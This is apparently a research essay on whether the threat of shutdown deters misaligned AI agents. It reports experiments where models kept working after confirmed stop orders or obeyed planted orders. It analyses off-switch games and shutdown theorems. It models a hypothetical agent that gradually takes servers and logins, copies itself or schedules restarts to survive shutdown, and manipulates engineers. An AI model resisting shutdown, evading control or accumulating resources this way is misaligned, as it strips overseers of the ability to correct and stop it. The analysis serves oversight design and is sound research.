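| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
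| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If shutdown orders are unsigned, outsiders can stop a model that obeys anyone, and a suspicious model may ignore its own operator. Being able to check the order reduced non-compliance in six of the seven models, so much of what looked like resistance was probably doubt about who had sent it. But in the developer conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine, and the most common stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3 received a warning that it had nearly used up its budget, along with an order to stop, and treated the warning as a reason to work faster.

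These low rates cover only what models do after a shutdown order arrives. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, whereas a misaligned AI might resist shutdown for the sake of a goal it acquired in training.

### Does the chance of punishment change what models do?

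To test deterrence, researchers have to attach a penalty to misconduct and vary how likely or how severe it is. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes one such design for an agent that buys supplies. The agent reads that a fine of $2,400 is "unlikely but possible", that one of $4,800 is "possible", or that one of $7,200 is "likely". With rough probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 per cent, the expected fines are $480, $2,400 and $5,760. Because the likelihood and size of the fine rise together, comparing the three levels cannot show which of the two matters to the agent. The difference is important for shutdown because overseers can often double the chance of catching a theft but cannot make shutdown twice as severe.

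Models differ greatly in how they respond to being watched. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies criminological theory to models that cheat on tasks, and tests a cue based on guardianship, the criminologists' term for the presence of someone who might step in. The cue cut Kimi K3's cheating from 95 to 43 per cent. It had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen models, although in hypothetical questions they were the ones that most often gave deterrence as their reason for refusing to cheat. A company therefore cannot rely on what its AI says about whether the threat of shutdown would restrain it. The paper suggests building guardianship into the agent's environment instead of stating it in the instructions. For the shipping company, that would mean a scheduler that cuts off excess jobs.

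Penalties can even make behaviour worse. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Some versions let players pay to punish one another, which often keeps contributions up among humans. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares eleven models in such a game, and contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment. Two Qwen models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also finds slightly lower contributions with punishment than without, perhaps partly because generous players attracted more of it, which would weaken the incentive to contribute.

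In these games, the penalty is losing points to another player, which is very different from being shut down by an owner, and no player tries to seize anything. Still, the games are evidence against the assumption that any capable AI will work out what a penalty implies and adjust its behavior. The first premise needs to be tested separately for each model, using penalties that depend on the model's conduct.

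### What overseers cannot see

Overseers are more likely to miss misconduct when the AI knows things they don't. The off-switch game, introduced by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, is a simple model of when an AI would defer to a human. The human and the AI want the same outcome, but the AI is unsure what the human prefers. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If the human knows everything relevant, waiting is always at least as good as acting, because she will block the action only when it would be bad.

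*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes the assumption that the human knows everything. In its example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the AI knows which. The table gives the payoff to both if the code runs. If it doesn't run, both get zero.

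| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. A human with version 1.0 expects −1 from letting the code run, so she blocks it. With version 2.0 she expects +2 and allows it. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. An AI that wants exactly what the human wants therefore does better by sometimes acting without asking her.

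Giving the human more information can make the AI wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI's best policy is to wait every time, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking and wait for the other, which gives an average of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for waiting every time. Garber and colleagues prove that extra information never lowers the payoff if both sides choose the best joint policy. But if the human ignores what she could infer from the AI's decision to wait, extra information can leave both worse off.

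For the shipping company, this means a skipped approval is weak evidence of misconduct, because the log entry would look the same whether the agent had good reasons its overseers couldn't see or wanted to keep some servers. Overseers who investigated every skipped approval would spend much of their time on helpful acts, and might start ignoring the alerts. They would learn more by checking how each action changed resources and permissions. Fuller reports from the AI could also help, since Garber and colleagues show that an AI able to report everything it sees can always wait without losing anything by it. But letting it report only part of what it sees can make it wait less often.

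The model gives overseers several advantages they may lack in practice. The human is rational, attention takes her no effort, the game lasts one round, and the AI has no reason to lie to her. A misaligned AI could use the same private information to make a theft look like a helpful shortcut. The second premise is therefore strongest for things a company can measure without the AI's help, such as processor hours, and weaker where the AI is the company's main source of information.

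### Would an AI leave the switch alone?

Once overseers have noticed misconduct, they need the shutdown to succeed. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems about agents that could interfere with their own shutdown button. Suppose that interfering lowers the chance of someone pressing the button from 30 to 10 per cent. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth nothing, doing nothing is worth 7 and interfering is worth 9. The first theorem generalises this. An agent that meets six conditions on its preferences and planning will try to stop the button being pressed if it prefers what happens when nobody presses it, and will try to get it pressed if it has the opposite preference.

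An agent with no preference would do neither, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that finds facts and always prefers more facts to fewer. There are six possible short runs, with zero to five facts, and six long ones, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent's preferences are consistent and it can compare any two runs, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. In the other thirty or more, it prefers either the longer or the shorter run, so it has a reason to interfere with the button. His third theorem shows that an agent with even a little patience will sometimes give up part of its goal now to influence the button later.

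Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) start from training instead. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that would have made it behave perfectly in the situations it met during training. The agent then faces a new situation in which one choice shuts it down and others lead to states it can keep returning to. If a set of rewards favours shutdown, swapping its rewards for shutdown and for one of these recurring states produces another set that fits the training equally well. If the agent hardly discounts the future, the new set favours staying on. The more recurring states there are, the less likely the agent is to choose shutdown.

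Thorstad argues that neither result shows that it is hard to build a competent AI that would stop when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. In the situation Thornley models, nobody has asked the agent to stop. A request can change what an agent does, as when a dog drops food it wants to eat because it was told to. A request from a worried human also gives an AI evidence that continuing may be disastrous. An agent that respected people's wishes would care whether it had defied a request, which violates one of Thornley's six conditions. In response to Krakovna and Kramar, Thorstad argues that training does shape behaviour in new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He considers the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues too narrow to establish that such an AI is hard to build, because the task involved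 no harm and only Grok 4 still resisted substantially once the instructions were explicit.

*The Shutdown Problem* anticipates part of this criticism. Thornley considers training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. He doubts that developers could ever be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, because they cannot yet predict or explain what their systems do and because "tampering" is a complicated idea. Thorstad replies that an agent needs this aversion only if it would otherwise ignore an urgent plea to avoid catastrophe, and that nobody has shown that it would.

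This is a good reply about catastrophes, but the third premise also has to hold for small offences. When the shipping company orders its agent to stop because of thirty misused processor hours, it has no catastrophe to warn the agent about. If the agent is misaligned, it may have known for weeks that its owners would disapprove. Some models in *ShutdownMod* confirmed an order to stop and then carried on just to finish repairing some code. The same data partly support Thorstad's view that reasons matter. In the developer conversations, models disobeyed 2.7 per cent of bare orders to stop, but 0.3 per cent of orders that explained that the requesting team had cancelled the task. They disobeyed 2.4 per cent of orders that cited a production emergency, so a reason may help mainly when it removes the point of finishing the task.

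It is also unclear how well good behaviour carries over to new settings. Qwen's rate of non-compliance was 0.9 per cent on one set of coding problems and 11.7 per cent on the other. These results are far from Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training provides no information about behaviour in new situations, but they vary too much for a company to rely on tests from a different kind of work. Gunter and colleagues prove a limited guarantee. If every nearly optimal way of behaving in the tested setting leads to shutdown within an average of *N* steps, then in a sufficiently similar setting, every way of behaving that is at least twice as close to optimal does so within *N* + 1.

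The guarantee fails if the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that looks much like shutdown but that it can leave. Even a tiny change to the setting can create such a state. For example, the route planner might write a scheduled job that restarts it at midnight after its process ends. Shutdown works only if overseers look for such jobs and for copies of the agent on other machines, and check again after the agent appears to have stopped.

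Developers could try to remove the motive for resisting shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's work, train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In small grid-shaped games, the agents collected close to the most coins possible for each length of game and were about as likely to end up in a short game as a long one. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities, since an ordinary agent would extend the game and collect more. The threat of shutdown also cannot deter an agent that loses nothing by it, so people would have to rely on noticing theft and stopping it.

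### Which losses can people make good?

Even a prompt, successful shutdown does not reverse what the AI has already done. People can undo some harms. For example, an engineer can reset the route planner's allowance of processor hours.

Some harms can't be undone, but people can compensate for them. Suppose the agent improves its score by moving a customer's refrigerated containers to a later ship, and $80,000 worth of fruit rots. If the company pays the full price of the fruit and apologizes, the customer may be almost as well off as before. Compensation requires someone who can pay and a loss that money can cover. If ten thousand agents from one developer made the same mistake in the same week, the bill would be $800 million, and the developer might not be able to pay it.

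Some harms allow neither remedy. If the delayed container held insulin and a patient died, no payment could compensate that patient. People could still switch the agent off and change how they ship medicine, but they would lose some of that control if the agent copied itself to an outside server that nobody could identify. The off switch would then stop only some of the copies, and the company could never be sure it had deleted them all.

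Many recoverable harms become unrecoverable with time. If the company keeps backups for four weeks, it can undo a change to its records of who may control an AI in the fourth week but perhaps not in the fifth. If it has a one-in-four chance of noticing the change each week, there is a 32 per cent chance that the change outlasts the backups. If the weekly chance is one in two, this falls to about 6 per cent. The company could also keep its backups of these records for a year, which would be cheap.

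Optimists also expect small failures to leave people better prepared. In its discussion of correction, Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes how weaker systems may misbehave first where the stakes are low, and how these "warning shots" give people evidence of the problem and a reason to spend money on it. The route planner's stray login, for instance, might lead the company to make every borrowed login expire at midnight. Developers have already learned from the shutdown experiments that models need clear instructions about which order takes priority and a way to check who gave it.

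Carlsmith also gives reasons why people may fail to correct a problem they have recognised. If they are in a hurry, they may train away the behaviour they saw without removing its cause. The AI could then learn to behave well wherever someone is likely to look. Correction also takes time, which people may not have if capabilities improve quickly or competitors will not wait.

The better the threat of shutdown deters takeover attempts, the fewer failed attempts people will see, so they will learn mostly from minor offences. A company that has traced two hundred unauthorised logins will probably be good at tracing logins, but it may have learned very little about what its agents would do with a real chance of taking control.

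## When do small gains add up until the threat no longer works?

A company that discovers an AI agent has stolen a login may reasonably record the theft and let the agent keep running if a shutdown would cost more than the login is worth. One such decision does little harm. The alarming reading of limited encroachment depends on many of them leaving the company unable to shut the agent down when it wants to.

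### When accepting a loss is the better bargain

Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* models this decision for two rival states. An aggressor can make a change without asking, and if it does, its rival either accepts the change or retaliates. Seven quantities determine what each side does. The letters for these quantities have different meanings from those in the earlier formulas.

| Symbol | Between states | Between the company and its agent |
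|---|---|---|
| *c* | Cost of the fait accompli to the aggressor | Effort the trespass takes, plus any dislike the agent has of deceit |
| *i* | Influence the aggressor gains and the rival loses | Access or resources the agent takes |
| *x_S* | Later gains the aggressor expects | What the agent expects to take afterwards |
| *x_R* | Later losses the rival fears | What the company fears losing afterwards |
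| *r* | Cost of retaliation to the rival | Routes and staff time lost in a shutdown |
| *v* | Chance that retaliation reverses the change | Chance that a shutdown stops the agent and recovers what it took |
| *u* | Punishment the aggressor suffers | What the agent loses by being shut down |

It is easiest to start with the rival's decision. If it accepts the change, it loses *i* + *x_R*. If it retaliates, it pays *r* for certain, and it still loses *i* + *x_R* when the retaliation fails, which happens with probability 1 − *v*. Accepting is therefore better when

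*i* + *x_R* < *r* + (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x_R*)

which simplifies to

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x_R*)

The right-hand side is the loss that retaliation would prevent on average. When retaliating would harm the rival more than that, the rival does better to tolerate the change.

If an aggressor expects acceptance, it gains *i* + *x_S* and loses *c*, so it goes ahead when *i* + *x_S* > *c*. If it expects retaliation, it keeps its gains only if the retaliation fails, which has probability 1 − *v*, and it suffers the punishment *u* either way. It then goes ahead only when (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x_S*) > *c* + *u*. If it is unsure, it weights the two cases by how likely it thinks acceptance is.

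The aggressor therefore wants a slice big enough to be worth taking and small enough for the rival to accept. That means *i* has to lie between *c* − *x_S* and *r*/*v* − *x_R*, and there is room between those limits when

*r* > *v*(*c* + *x_R* − *x_S*)

Maass uses this inequality to identify five conditions that favour salami tactics: the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the change is hard to reverse, the aggressor loses little by carrying out the fait accompli, the rival has little fear of further losses, and the aggressor expects further gains. The inequality is not quite sufficient, because the upper limit on *i* must also be above zero. If *x_R* is greater than *r*/*v*, the rival will retaliate over any slice, however small.

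States can improve these conditions for themselves, and an AI agent could too. It could start copies of itself on other machines, which would lower *v*. It could send its requests to the engineers who like it best, which would lower *c*, much as an expanding state relies on sympathetic locals. To keep *x_R* low, it could blame a sub-agent it had launched, as governments blame private adventurers. Even a failed trespass shows the agent what its overseers will tolerate. Maass points out that none of this requires an advance plan, since early successes can create unforeseen opportunities.

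A company is easier to exploit than a state in one respect. Maass assumes a lasting rivalry, in which leaders tend to overestimate each other's ambitions, so *x_R* is often high before anything happens. The shipping company doesn't regard its route planner as a rival. It sees the agent as good software with a minor flaw, so it may hardly fear further losses.

### What each acceptance does to the next decision

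Maass models one fait accompli and one response. The model includes later gains and losses only as the amounts each side expects, and it holds *v* constant. But if the agent uses what it has taken to make itself harder to stop, each acceptance lowers *v* for the next decision.

Suppose the shipping company has bought a backup planner, which cuts the cost of a week's shutdown from $2 million to $1.2 million. In units of $100,000, *r* is 12. The agent gives itself the authority to approve some of its own server requests, and the company values the lost control at 4. A shutdown has a 90 per cent chance of restoring it.

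If the company fears further losses of 6, a shutdown would save it 0.9 × (4 + 6) = 9 on average. That is less than 12, so it accepts the change. It would accept even if shutdown were certain to work, because the total loss is only 10. If it fears further losses of 40, a shutdown would save 0.9 × 44 = 39.6 on average, which is more than 12, so it chooses shutdown.

Suppose the company accepts, and the agent keeps taking steps of the same size. Each one lowers *v* by 0.065, perhaps because the agent can now approve another kind of request or has another scheduled job that restarts it. After ten steps *v* is 0.25. By then the managers may be alarmed enough to fear losses of 40, but a shutdown would save only 0.25 × 44 = 11, so they no longer act. They are as resolute as before and a shutdown costs the same, but the fall in *v* means it is no longer worthwhile. If the company had also come to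 depend more on the agent, *r* would have risen and this point would have come sooner.

Whether the company acts in time depends on how quickly its fear grows. If *x_R* starts at 6 and rises by 3 with each accepted step, the company shuts the agent down after two steps. If it rises by only 2 per step, the expected saving from a shutdown peaks at about 11.5 after four steps. Because the saving never reaches 12, the company never shuts the agent down.

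Repairs make a large difference. If engineers undo most of the damage after each step, so that *v* falls by only 0.015, it is still 0.75 after ten steps, and a shutdown would save 33. But at the forty-second step *v* drops below 12/44, or about 0.27, where even a fear of 40 no longer justifies a shutdown. To stop the decline, the engineers have to repair older damage as well as damage from the latest step. If they undid a fifth of all the accumulated damage between steps, *v* would settle at 0.575, and a shutdown would still save about 25. In this example, undoing a little over a tenth each time is just enough to keep *v* above 12/44.

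As *v* falls, the company becomes less willing to respond, and it also takes a harsher response to deter the agent. Suppose the agent values the current slice at 4 and later ones at 20, and trespassing lowers its payoff by 1. If *v* is 0.9 and the agent expects retaliation, it expects to keep 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 on average, so any punishment worse than 1.4 deters it. If *v* is 0.25, it expects to keep 18 on average, so the punishment has to be worse than 17.

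### Giving way with full foresight

The managers in this example get into trouble because they are slow to see where the steps are leading, but seeing it from the start might not save them. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies two states that know everything about each other and foresee every later demand. In each period, one state proposes a division of the territory, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything, and each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the period before. Fearon proves that war never happens if the states don't prefer gambles, the territory can be divided as finely as anyone likes, and small changes in territory make only small changes in the odds of winning.

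To see how the yielding side can lose everything without a fight, take the simplest case, in which a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Let *x* be the aggressor's share, *F* the cost of fighting to the other side, and *δ* the discount factor. Holding all the territory for one period is worth 1. Averaged over all future periods, fighting now is worth

1 − *x* − *F*(1 − *δ*)

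to the yielding side. It could instead give up a slice *s* and fight one period later, which is worth

1 − *x* − *s* − *δF*(1 − *δ*)

If the deterring side waits, it loses *s* but saves *F*(1 − *δ*)² by putting off the losses from a war. It will therefore accept any slice up to *F*(1 − *δ*)². In the next period it faces the same choice from a slightly worse position, and it puts off the war again.

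With *F* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.9, the slice is 0.5 per cent, and a state that starts with half the territory has none left after 100 periods. With *δ* at 0.99, the process takes 10,000 periods. A yielding side that cares more about the future still gives up some territory each time, though less of it.

Fearon compares this with a dispute over something that does not affect future power. In that case, with *δ* at 0.9, the yielding side would hand over 5 per cent at once and never need to give up more. When the territory does affect power, it takes ten periods to lose the same 5 per cent, and the losses continue. Knowing the consequences makes the yielding side resist each slice more, but it still yields. Fearon concludes that nobody will believe a threat to fight over a thin enough slice.

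Fearon gets different results when power does not rise in proportion to territory. Under offence dominance, each gain in territory improves a side's odds of winning a war more than proportionately, and a side that is far enough ahead gradually weakens the other through repeated concessions. Under defence dominance, each gain improves the odds less than proportionately, and the concessions stop at a stable balance.

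The next table applies Fearon's formula to an AI that makes demands and people who can either accept them or try to shut it down permanently. *F* is again 0.5 and *δ* is 0.9. The first column gives the AI's chance of surviving a shutdown attempt when it controls a share *x* of all resources.

| AI's chance of surviving | Final share if it starts with 1% | Final share if it starts with 50% |
|---|---|---|
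| *x* | Everything | Everything |
| 1.5*x* − 0.25 (but never below 0 or above 1) | 5% | Everything |
| 0.5*x* + 0.25 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5*x* | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, where gains compound, an AI that starts with 1 per cent stays small. People would win any fight against it, and they let it have 5 per cent only because that much isn't worth fighting over. The tipping point is 40 per cent, so an AI that somehow began with 50 per cent would end up with everything.

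Diminishing returns do stop the process, but the AI may already hold a large share of resources by then. In the third row, an AI with hardly any resources has a one-in-four chance of surviving a shutdown, and people keep making concessions until it has 60 per cent of resources. In the last row, people have a built-in advantage and would win three times out of four against an AI that held half of all resources. The AI then stops at 10 per cent. An optimist who relies on diminishing returns therefore also has to show that people start with such an advantage. Nobody has measured how an AI's chance of surviving a shutdown rises with the resources it controls.

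The result in the first row also depends on letting one side make all the demands, and a different bargaining procedure could change it. Fearon proves that his broad conclusions about offence and defence dominance hold for almost any procedure in which both sides can always choose to fight, provided that all the concessions go in one direction.

The model has only two sides, and Fearon notes that adding more could lead to more complicated coalitions. With several AI agents, one may take servers that another wanted, which gives the second a reason to report the theft or take them back. This competition could keep any single agent's share small. But it would protect the company's share much less if every agent took servers from the company's reserve, or if the agents found it easier to cooperate with each other than to complain to the managers.

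### What makes the yielding side fight

If any of Fearon's three conditions fails, the side that has been yielding may fight instead. He sets aside the case of leaders who like gambling with their countries' survival, which he thinks is rare. The other two cases have plausible counterparts in software.

Some things cannot be taken a little at a time. In the simplest case above, the yielding side would rather fight than permanently give up more than 5 per cent. If territory came only in blocks of 10 per cent, it would refuse to give up a block, and the aggressor, which would also be worse off after a war, would leave the boundary where it was. Similarly, an AI agent can take processor time by the minute, but it cannot take billing access gradually if the only login covers the whole billing system. Finely graded permissions are usually good security practice because they limit what each login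 can do. But they also let an agent gain access in small steps, so a company that uses them needs to monitor the total.

A single gain may also cause a sudden jump in power. Fearon's example is strategic ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives a military advantage out of proportion to its size. A state that would become much weaker by giving up such ground may prefer to fight at once. Its opponent might promise not to exploit the advantage, but nobody would believe the promise once the opponent had the means to break it. For the shipping company, the file that determines who may revoke the agent's access has similar strategic value. If changing it would raise the agent's chance of surviving a shutdown from 20 to 80 per cent, managers who understood this would shut the agent down before it could make the change. They can do this only if they know which file matters, and the agent may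 know the system better than they do.

Managers may also not know what the agent wants. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell, 1996) analyses a declining state that is unsure of a rising state's aims. The declining state would rather satisfy limited aims than fight, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight as early as possible because it is getting weaker. If it stands firm early, it fights from a stronger position but runs a higher risk of fighting an unnecessary war. Powell finds that in equilibrium the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

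The shipping company's figures show why waiting can be tempting. Suppose the agent's first trespass costs 4, and there is a 70 per cent chance that it will stop there and a 30 per cent chance that it will go on to cause further losses of 40. The company can shut it down now, never shut it down, or wait for five more steps, by which time its aims will be clear. Never acting costs 16 on average. Shutting it down now costs 12, plus a tenth of that 16 in case the shutdown fails, for a total of 13.6. If the company waits, it loses only 4 when the agent's aims are limited. When they are unlimited, it pays 12 for a late shutdown that has only a 57.5 per cent chance of working, and its total expected loss is 30.7. Waiting therefore costs 12.0 on average, the least of the three options.

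Waiting remains the best choice until the chance that the agent's aims are unlimited reaches about 37 per cent. If the company had to choose between acting now and never acting, it would act above 23 per cent. Being able to learn more therefore leads it to put off some shutdowns it would otherwise order. Delaying is the right decision, but about a third of the time it leaves the company with a much weaker switch against a determined agent. If repairs held the fall in *v* to 0.015 a step, the expected loss from waiting would drop to 8.7, and waiting would be the best choice even if the company thought the agent's aims were probably unlimited.

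In *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, Hastey (2020) models a rising state that can change things on its own. He concludes that any shift in power can lead to faits accomplis if the rising state loses little enough by carrying them out, which challenges the older view that a rising state waits until it is nearly as strong as its rival. He also finds that preventive war can occur under weaker conditions than earlier models suggested. If these findings applied to AI, petty trespasses could begin while people could still easily stop the system, and people might be readier to stop it than Fearon's calculations imply.

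### Judging the series instead of the step

An optimist can reply that managers don't have to consider each trespass separately. After the third, they can ask what the agent has gained from all three and whether a shutdown would recover it all. Repetition should also make them more suspicious. Maass accepts that frequent and brazen faits accomplis make an aggressor's ambitions look unlimited, but adds that, judging by history, others may still not respond.

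The reply makes a substantial difference in the invented example. The table shows the average saving from a shutdown when *v* falls by 0.065 a step. The company acts when that saving is above 12.

| Steps already accepted | *v* | Latest step only, fear of 6 | Whole series, fear of 6 | Latest step only, fear of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 39.6 |
| 2 | 0.770 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 33.9 |
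| 5 | 0.575 | 5.8 | 17.3 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| 11 | 0.185 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 8.1 |

A company with a fear of 6 never acts if it considers only the latest slice. If it counts the whole series, it acts when the agent takes its third slice, even though it is no more worried about the future. But once it has accepted eleven slices, a shutdown is too unreliable to be worth ordering, even to recover all twelve.

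Fearon's yielding state also considers the whole series of slices but still gives way, because its opponent can choose the size of each one. In the company example, every slice is worth 4, but an agent that knew how its managers calculated could take less each time, or pause whenever the total came close to provoking them. To prevent this, the company has to commit to a limit that it will enforce even when the step that crosses it is tiny.

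Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, show how such a commitment can make waiting safe. In their model, a challenger may launch a small attack and then a larger one. Some challengers will launch the small attack whatever happens, and then try to withdraw. The defender announces its punishments in advance and suffers a loss if it later goes back on them. When punishing would harm all defenders equally, the best credible policy is to leave the small attack unpunished and promise to punish the large one. Challengers that aren't bound to launch the small attack then never attack, and some of those that do launch it withdraw on their own.

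Suppose the small attack is worth 0.5 to an ordinary challenger and the large one is worth 1. The promised punishment must then be 1.5. If the defender loses twice as much as it inflicts, it loses 3 by punishing. But if only one challenger in five is sure to attack, and half of those manage to withdraw, there is only a 10 per cent chance that the defender will have to punish. Its expected loss from the promise is therefore 0.3, and it will keep the promise if it would lose at least that much by breaking it. This works because the defender must decide whether to back out before any attack takes place. If it could wait until after the large attack, it would keep the promise only if it would lose at least 3 by backing out.

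In this version of the model, patience is a sign of strength. Levine and Ohanian also describe cases in which defenders differ in strength and a strong one punishes the small attack to show its strength. A weak defender then reveals its weakness by doing nothing, and suffers the larger attack as well.

Two features of the model make waiting look safer than it may be for the shipping company. The first attack doesn't make the defender any less able to punish the second, so the model has no equivalent of the fall in *v*. The second attack is also large and unmistakable, whereas the route planner may take another thirty hours every week without ever doing anything that looks like the offence the managers were waiting for. The advantage of committing early, before enforcement would require a large sacrifice, still carries over.

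A cumulative limit is one way to do that. Suppose the company investigates any agent whose processor time rises by more than 5 per cent in a week. The route planner gains 30 hours a week, which is 3 per cent of its original 1,000 and a smaller share of every later total, so it never triggers an investigation. But it would exceed a limit of 10 per cent above its original allowance in the fourth week, when it reaches 1,120 hours. The baseline has to stay fixed until a person deliberately changes it, because otherwise the hours stolen last month would count as part of this month's allowance.

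The limit should also cover all the company's agents together. If ten route planners each kept 90 extra hours, none would exceed its own 10 per cent limit, but together they would hold 900 hours that nobody had granted. Maass recommends holding states responsible for the third parties they sponsor. Similarly, anything a sub-agent takes should count against the agent that launched it.

The company must also be willing to enforce the limit when the agent crosses it. If the only penalty is a shutdown that costs $1.2 million, the manager will wonder whether the hundred-and-first unauthorised hour justifies the expense. It would be better for the scheduler to reset the allowance to 1,000 automatically and suspend the agent's right to request more. That would cost the company very little, so the agent would have good reason to expect it.

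Processor hours suit a limit like this because anyone can add them up. Logins are harder to limit, since a login for creating suppliers and one for approving payments may each be harmless until the same agent holds both. The company would have to limit combinations of access as well as the number of logins. It could hardly limit the agent's influence over its managers this way, because nobody can reliably measure that influence.

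### Stopping the slice before it is taken

Maass draws a remedy from each of his five conditions. Defenders should make retaliation less burdensome for themselves, prevent changes they cannot reverse, make such changes more burdensome for the aggressor, watch for repeated offences, and discourage hopes of further gains. He most emphasises denial and a range of lesser punishments. He doubts the value of threatening a major war after the event, because the aggressor will usually have picked a target that isn't worth one.

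A lighter punishment can make the company willing to act again. It might lose only 3 by cancelling a login, instead of the 12 it loses from a shutdown. In the original example a response would save 9 on average, so the company would now respond to the first trespass, even with a fear of only 6. But a lighter punishment may not be enough to stop the agent. If the agent loses only 1 when its login is cancelled, its total loss from a trespass is 2, while it can still expect to keep gains worth 2.4. If the response recovered the gains 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, the agent could expect to keep only 1.2 and would have no reason to try. Light punishments therefore work best when they are also likely to recover the gains.

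Denial acts earlier. If the scheduler stops every job at the thousandth hour, the company doesn't need to decide afterwards whether thirty hours are worth a response. To get more time, the agent would have to attempt something more serious, such as breaking into the scheduler, and the company would have little trouble justifying a shutdown for that. Maass favours the same arrangement between states, arguing that troops stationed in a threatened area are more useful if they strengthen its defences than if they only show that an attack would bring a larger response later.

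The obstacle may have to be large, because an agent that expects the first slice to lead to many more will accept some difficulty to get it. If the agent values the first slice at 4 and later ones at 20 in total, and expects its managers to accept them, it will try unless the obstacle reduces the value of trying by more than 24. A credible cumulative limit that allowed only one further slice would reduce the 20 to 4, so any obstacle that reduced the value of trying by more than 8 would be enough. Denial and cumulative limits are therefore more effective together than either is alone.

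Denial always requires some sacrifice, and Maass acknowledges that defenders may not want to sacrifice much for the minor interests that salami tactics usually target. Denial is easier in software because a company can apply one scheduler rule to every agent it runs with hardly any extra effort. The main drawback is that the rule also prevents honest work. A hard limit would have blocked the storm forecast for which the route planner first requested extra servers. The company could let a person approve exceptions. If that person approved thirty more hours every week, for a good reason each time, the agent would end the year with as many hours as if it had stolen them, although every request would have been authorized.

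## What does the record of states under nuclear deterrence show?

The shipping company's figures are invented, and people have not threatened AI systems with shutdown for long enough to leave a useful record. But states have lived under the threat of nuclear war for more than seventy years, and their history gives some evidence on whether deterring large wars makes small conflicts more common and whether a state that gets away with a small gain goes on to take more.

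### Small conflicts between nuclear powers

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. He found that the odds of war fell steeply when both had them, but that such pairs took more risks in lesser disputes. He concluded that this stability–instability paradox was real. When only one state had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were more likely.

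Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, disputed both findings about pairs of nuclear powers. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013), describing their replication of the study, attribute an overestimate of that size to a computational error. Using methods they consider better, they found that two nuclear powers were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight a war, nor significantly more or less belligerent at low levels of conflict.

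Much of the disagreement about war comes from a count of zero in the data. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) gives the counts from Rauchhaus's data, in which each observation is one pair of states in one year.

| | Observations | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Both states have nuclear weapons | 805 | 0 |
| All other pairs | 454,814 | 62 |

When one group has no wars, the best-fitting estimate of the effect is infinite, so any finite number a statistics program reports depends on where it stopped searching. But zero wars would also be the most likely result if nuclear weapons made no difference. At the rate for the other pairs, 805 observations would contain about 0.11 wars on average, so the chance of seeing none is about 90 per cent.

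Bell and Miller used a standard correction for this problem, which in its simplest form adds half an observation to each combination of weapons and war. Beiser-McGrath shows that this correction can reverse the result. Adding half a war to the 806 observations of pairs of nuclear powers makes their war rate appear about four and a half times that of the other pairs, although they fought no wars. He prefers a correction that keeps the estimate in the right direction. But when he applied it to economic sanctions and war, where the data have a similar gap, the result mostly reflected his starting assumption.

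A single border war could also reverse the result. The 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war. Counting it would give a rate of one war in 805 observations, about nine times the rate in the other pairs.

The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. If rivals of the kind that acquire nuclear weapons would otherwise go to war in 1 per cent of years, 805 observations should contain about eight wars, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 3 in 10,000. The record is therefore strong evidence for deterrence when compared with dangerous rivals, but unremarkable when compared with all pairs of states.

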